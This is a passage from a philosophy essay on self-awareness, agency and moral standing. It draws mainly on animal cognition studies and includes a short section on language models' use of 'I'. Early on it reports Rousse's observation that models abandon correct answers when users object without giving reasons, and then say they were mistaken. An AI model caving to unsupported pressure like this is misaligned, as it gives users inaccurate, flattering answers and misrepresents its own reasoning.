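- care about resolving the conflict because it aims at the truth; and
- revise a commitment because the evidence has shown it to be wrong.

The agents in Wu and Xiao's game do something that resembles the second and fourth when they detect that a signal went wrong and send another. But they detect only faulty transmission, which they correct because this tends to earn more reward. They cannot evaluate whether their partner should believe the signal.

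Rousse argues that current language models clearly fail. A user can often get a model to abandon a correct answer by objecting without giving a reason. When the model replies that it was mistaken, Rousse says, it is producing a suitable response rather than withdrawing a belief. In standard use, the model also carries nothing it learns in one conversation into the next.

Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. A developer could give a model a lasting record of its claims and train it to resist unsupported objections. Rousse would still ask whether the model revised a claim because the claim was false or only because its input had changed. A single conversation could not settle this. Researchers could learn more by varying the evidence and the social pressure separately, over many topics, to see which one led the model to revise its claims. Even then, Rousse could say that the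 model doesn't care about the truth, and it is unclear what further behaviour would show that it did.

### Language models and the word "I"

Unlike an infant, who has a body to keep track of but no word for herself, a language model uses "I" fluently without having a body. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what the word could refer to when a chatbot uses it. It might be the trained model, the process running on a company's computers, or one particular conversation. If a chatbot says that talking to users will help it improve, "I" can't mean only the present conversation, which will be over before any retraining. If it says "When I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively", "I" seems to mean only that conversation. A person's living body usually settles who "I" is, but for a chatbot, the rule that "I" refers to whoever produced the word leaves several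 candidates. Shanahan thinks there is no need to choose among them. He discusses chatbots of early 2024, excluding those with tools or memory between conversations.

Language models can nevertheless say true things about themselves that nobody told them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices without describing the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Their answers depended on their own training, so they were not just repeating how people use "I". This shows that a system can use information about itself in first-person sentences without getting that information from a body, though the models learned such sentences from people who had bodies. It is not evidence of experience, or of the commitment to truth that Rousse requires. A harder test would be to give a model a fact about itself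 under a description it did not at first recognize as its own, just as Oedipus did not know that he was the slayer of Laius, and see whether its behaviour changed once it could work out who fitted the description.

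## Which kinds of agency need which kinds of self-awareness

How much self-awareness an agent needs depends on how demanding our definition of agency is. Steward's definition in *Animals aren't persons, but is it time for a neologism?* (2016) is fairly undemanding. An agent must be able to move its body, have some form of subjectivity and simple intentional states such as trying and wanting, and settle for itself how certain parts of its body move. She thinks earthworms probably qualify, though she doubts that they have pre-reflective self-awareness. A woman who wonders whether she acted out of spite, and then apologizes, is an agent in a much more demanding sense.

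*Are animals persons?* (Rowlands, 2016) mentions a submissive chimpanzee that keeps away from food because of a dominant one. Suppose a banana lies in the open and the dominant chimpanzee is sitting nearby. The table lists things the submissive chimpanzee might do, or would have to do to count as an agent in a more demanding sense.

| Kind of agency | What the chimpanzee does | Is self-related information enough? |
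|---|---|---|
| Controlling movement | Reaches for the banana | Yes |
| Pursuing a goal flexibly | Leaves the banana when the rival gets up | Yes |
| Finding its way | Takes a new route to a fruit tree | Yes |
| Allowing for what others see | Creeps up to the banana behind a boulder | Probably not |
| Planning | Saves food for tomorrow | For simple plans |
| Judging its motives | Asks whether fear is a good reason to leave | No |
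| Answering to others | Accepts blame for taking the banana | No |

### Leaving the banana

The chimpanzee can reach for the banana without being aware of itself, just as people catch balls without knowing how their gaze is moving. When the rival gets up, the chimpanzee also has to weigh its hunger against its fear. It must represent the rival, who could be anywhere, but it doesn't have to represent itself in the same way. Neither does a frog when it sees a fly to its left.

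Perry makes a similar point about a hen that flees from mean roosters but not from docile chickens. She needs ideas of the other birds to keep track of which is which, but she can find a piece of corn without any idea of herself. Perry thinks an animal needs something like an idea of itself once it can learn about itself the way it learns about others, as when it sees itself in a mirror.

A rival can create the same need without a mirror. To reach the banana unseen, the chimpanzee has to know whether it is visible to the rival, and it can't learn this from feelings in its own body. In 2006, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported that eight chimpanzees competing with a human for food chose routes hidden from the human's view. They did this from their first trials, sometimes taking a long detour.

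Daniel Povinelli and colleagues object to such evidence in general, arguing that an animal could learn a rule for how others behave after facing in a certain direction, without understanding that others see anything. But a chimpanzee that used this rule to hide would still have to treat its own body as one of the things a rival might be facing.

The chimpanzee could also be following a simpler rule: go wherever it can't see the rival's face. Researchers could test this with a screen that the chimpanzee can see through but the rival can't. If the chimpanzee looked at the screen from both sides and then crept along behind it while watching the rival's face, the simpler rule wouldn't explain its choice. It would apparently be representing its own body as something others can see, which goes beyond using self-related information. This doesn't require language, and it doesn't obviously require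 a concept.

### Does a map need a marker for oneself?

The chimpanzee also has to know where it is. Desert ants show how little an animal needs for this. An ant wanders from its nest in search of food and then runs almost straight back, because it keeps a running total of the distances and directions it has walked, a process biologists call path integration. If the ant has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, its nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. If an experimenter moves the ant before it heads home, it still runs in the same direction for about the same distance, and searches where the nest would have been if the ant had not been moved.

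In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then changed the length of their legs. On the way home, ants on stilts ran about 15 metres and ants with shortened legs ran about 6. Ants seem to measure distance by their strides, so changing their leg length made them misjudge where the nest was. But the running total only has to give the nest's distance and direction from the ant, and it can do that without containing anything that stands for the ant.

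A map shows how places are related to one another. In the early 1980s, Richard Morris trained rats to swim to a platform hidden just below the surface of cloudy water. When he started them from a new point, they could still swim fairly directly to it, which they couldn't have done by repeating a memorized series of turns. To use a map in this way, an animal has to know where it is and which way it is facing:

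turn = direction from the animal to its goal − direction the animal is facing

Suppose we measure directions clockwise from north. If the chimpanzee is facing east and a fruit tree is due north of it, the chimpanzee has to turn 0 − 90 = −90 degrees, a quarter turn to the left, to face the tree. The direction to the tree depends on where the chimpanzee is, which is why maps in shopping centres have an arrow marked "You are here".

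A brain's map may not need a separate "you are here" arrow. John O'Keefe discovered cells in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that fire when the rat is in a particular place, so which cells are firing can indicate where the rat is. The firing doesn't mark who is there, but a map that only ever guides one animal doesn't have to.

An animal's spatial map may also include other animals. In 2018, two research teams reported cells in the hippocampus of bats and rats that respond to another animal's position. A brain with such cells has to distinguish that position from the animal's own, but it could do so by marking only the other animal. A map that includes another animal therefore doesn't prove that the animal using it represents itself.

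To judge whether it can climb the tree before the rival arrives, the chimpanzee needs information about its own speed and strength as well as the tree's location, much as a bee approaching a narrow gap needs information about its wingspan. The chimpanzee would have more use for self-representation if it watched itself and the rival climb in a mirror or on film and then compared the two.

### Planning for tomorrow

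Browning and Veit describe several animals that seem to plan. Despite present temptations, Eurasian jays store food they will need later. Chimpanzees carry their best tools with them to use again, and Sumatran orangutans call out their travel plans a day ahead. Browning and Veit distinguish these cases from squirrels burying nuts, which could be instinctive.

Some researchers treat planning for a future need as evidence of self-awareness because they think planners represent themselves as the ones who will act later. A jay that plans this way must distinguish what it will want from what it wants now, but it may not have to represent *whose* want it will be. If it stores food only for itself, representing something like "nuts will be wanted here" is enough. Rowlands draws a similar distinction about memory. A dog that meets another dog again may remember only "This is familiar", without thinking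 "I have seen this dog before".

An animal needs to know more about itself if its plan has to allow for its own weaknesses. In 2007, Theodore Evans and Michael Beran gave chimpanzees sweets that kept accumulating until the animals reached for them. The chimpanzees played with toys more when the sweets were within reach than when they weren't, as if to distract themselves. But they may just have learned that playing led to more sweets. If a chimpanzee found new distractions when it faced new temptations, this would suggest it could predict its own behaviour as it predicts a rival's.

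### Judging one's own motives

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes wanting things from wanting to have or act on certain desires. Someone has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him, so he feels helpless when he takes the drug. The other doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt calls agents without second-order volitions wantons, and includes all nonhuman animals and very young children among them.

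On this view, the chimpanzee that leaves the banana is a wanton, because its fear is stronger than its hunger but it has no preference about which should win. *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* takes deception by great apes as a sign of second-order volition. But a chimpanzee that hides from a rival is trying to change what the rival sees, which doesn't require any attitude to its own desires. The chimpanzees that played with toys come closer to second-order volition, if they were trying not to act on their desire for sweets.

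Christine Korsgaard connects agency with reflection for a different reason. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Once the person asks this, the strength of the impulse can't settle the question. She needs a principle she can endorse, and which principles she can endorse depends on how she understands herself, perhaps as a friend or a mother. Korsgaard thinks that animals also act, but that their instincts determine how they respond. The chimpanzee perceives the rival as something to flee from, but it doesn't ask whether its fear is a reason to flee.

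Both accounts require an agent to think about her own desires, so pre-reflective self-awareness is not enough. Baker, in *Human Persons as Social Entities*, argues that such reflection also requires language. She distinguishes two stages of the first-person perspective:

- The rudimentary stage is a nonconceptual capacity for conscious, intentional behaviour. Human infants and many other mammals have it.
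- The robust stage is the ability to conceive of oneself as oneself in the first person. It requires a self-concept.

Baker thinks the robust stage allows people to rank their goals, reflect on their motives, plan for their future and take responsibility. An infant differs from a chimpanzee because she also has the capacity to develop it.

To show that the robust stage requires language and other speakers, Baker imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has never had a language. Crusoe points at a shark and says "shark", then later points at a dolphin and says "shark" again. Without other speakers, nothing makes the second use a mistake, because his word could have meant "shark or dolphin" all along.

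But a creature can discover a mistake without other speakers. A chimpanzee that approaches a rival as if he were harmless may get bitten. Baker could answer that the bite shows only that an expectation failed, not exactly what the chimpanzee had represented. That answer is less convincing for a representation of oneself, because the body that the representation helps to control could determine whom it is about.

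Reflection may also give people less control than Frankfurt and Korsgaard suppose. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the desire it opposes. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires. This explains why she stops questioning herself, but not why her commitment should have authority. *The moral dimension of pre-reflective self-awareness* (Monsó, 2016) describes a related objection from Rowlands (2012), that reflecting on a motive gives someone control over it only if she already controls her reflections. Rowlands still thinks reflection matters to responsibility, because people can use it to understand their motives.

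If the chimpanzee takes the banana and the rival attacks it for this an hour later, the chimpanzee may learn to avoid the rival without accepting any blame. To accept blame, it would have to recognize itself as the one who took the banana and understand that others can object to what it did. Monsó suggests that responsibility may also require moral motives, moral judgement and an understanding of other minds. These requirements go far beyond having a perspective, as does Rousse's demand that an artificial system stand behind its claims.

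### Rowlands on animal persons

Rowlands argues that many animals are persons even if they can't reflect on themselves. He begins with John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. On this definition, a person's mental states have to be unified. Many philosophers assume that people unify them by recognizing them all as their own.

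Rowlands objects, much as Hurley did, that adding another mental state can't unite mental states in one person. Four thoughts might all belong to one person, or two people might have two each. A fifth thought, that the four belong together, would itself have to belong to the same person as the other four.

Pre-reflective self-awareness avoids this problem, in Rowlands's view, because it is part of each experience and not a further thought. A woman who sees a book as a book expects its appearance to change if *she* moves. Seeing an empty chair as somewhere to sit depends on her body, since the chair would be no use to someone twelve feet tall. Rowlands concludes that she is aware of her body in seeing the chair this way.

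But what she sees can depend on her body without her being aware of it, just as a catcher's success can depend on an angle she knows nothing about. Rowlands also proposes a test for pre-reflective self-awareness. A state that isn't explicitly about its subject passes if anyone in that state who could think about herself would be disposed to do so. The dog remembers only "This is familiar", but if it could think about itself, it would be disposed to think "I have seen this dog before".

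The test concerns what the dog would think if it had an ability it lacks. Schear could accept that and still deny that the dog is aware of itself now. Similarly, an infant would understand Greek if she had learned it, but she doesn't understand it now.

The argument about unity has another gap. If an awareness of the subject is part of each experience, nothing else has to connect the two. But two people's experiences would each include such an awareness, so finding it in all four thoughts wouldn't show that the thoughts belonged to one person. What unites the chimpanzee's hunger and fear may be that they compete to control the same body. Rowlands replies to such proposals that animals have bodies and brains too, so they could still be persons. This may save his conclusion, but if a body or brain provides the unity, self-awareness isn't needed for it.

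Steward agrees that many animals have pre-reflective self-awareness, but objects that "person" ordinarily means a human being and suggests the new word "animon" instead. She also doubts that simple intentional states guarantee a unified mental life, since earthworms probably have such states. Andrews (2016) thinks many of the sceptical responses to Rowlands come from a worry about counting too many creatures as persons. That worry alone doesn't show which step of his argument is wrong. In his later book *Can Animals Be Persons?*, Rowlands (2019) describes a person as an individual with consciousness, rationality, self-awareness and awareness of others, and still thinks many animals qualify.

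### Self-awareness and moral standing

Browning and Veit agree with Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer that an animal's suffering matters morally because it matters to the animal. This argument requires only that the animal can feel, so if the rival bites the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee's pain matters whether or not the chimpanzee is aware of itself. Animal Ethics' *Consciousness and self-consciousness* likewise holds that consciousness alone determines whether a being can be harmed, though self-consciousness may affect the ways it can be harmed.

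An opposing tradition, which includes Thomas Aquinas, draws on Aristotle's distinction between a soul that feels and a soul that reasons. On one version, animal suffering is not a real problem because animals don't experience it rationally. Browning and Veit reply that this would also exclude some humans whose suffering plainly matters. Infants, for example, can't reflect on their pain. Few people would accept this consequence.

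Browning and Veit still allow that self-awareness might increase an animal's moral status. They cite Jeff McMahan, who would protect the welfare of all sentient creatures but give special rights to persons, meaning those with a lasting sense of self and goals for the future. That is much more than nonconceptual self-awareness. Browning and Veit add that degrees of personhood can justify differences in status among animals only if we would accept the same differences among humans. Hardly anyone thinks an infant's pain matters less than an adult's. Special rights are easier to defend if they protect something infants lack, such as long-term plans.

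Browning and Veit also argue that self-aware animals can suffer in more ways, including from boredom, loneliness, shame, guilt and hopelessness. Shame seems to require awareness of oneself as others see one. But a puppy could miss its mother without any idea of itself, so loneliness may require only the ability to feel. Self-awareness can also make suffering easier to bear. A woman at the dentist can tell herself that she will be home in an hour, but an animal in pain may not have that comfort.

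If the rival kills the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee loses whatever good experiences it would have had. This is a reason to think death is bad for the chimpanzee even if it isn't self-aware, as long as it can feel. Browning and Veit think death also harms persons by frustrating their plans and their desire for a future. Death could harm an animal in this way only if the animal thinks of the future as its own, and storing food for tomorrow doesn't show that it does.

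Philosophers who connect full agency with reflection can still deny that moral standing requires it. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that people have duties to animals because things can be good or bad for animals, although animals can't have duties in return. Passing a test of self-recognition has also made little legal difference so far. Lawyers asked New York's courts to release Happy, the elephant that passed the mirror test, from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. In 2022, the state's highest court ruled by five votes to two that the protection against unlawful detention the lawyers relied on applies only to humans, though the judges accepted that elephants are intelligent.

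Of these arguments about animals' status, only Rowlands's argument for personhood needs nonconceptual self-awareness. Monsó argues that pre-reflective self-awareness matters morally because any creature that has it is sentient, and people should be concerned about what happens to sentient creatures. But on her account, the reason for concern is that the creature can feel, so people would have the same reason to care about an animal that could feel pain without any self-awareness.
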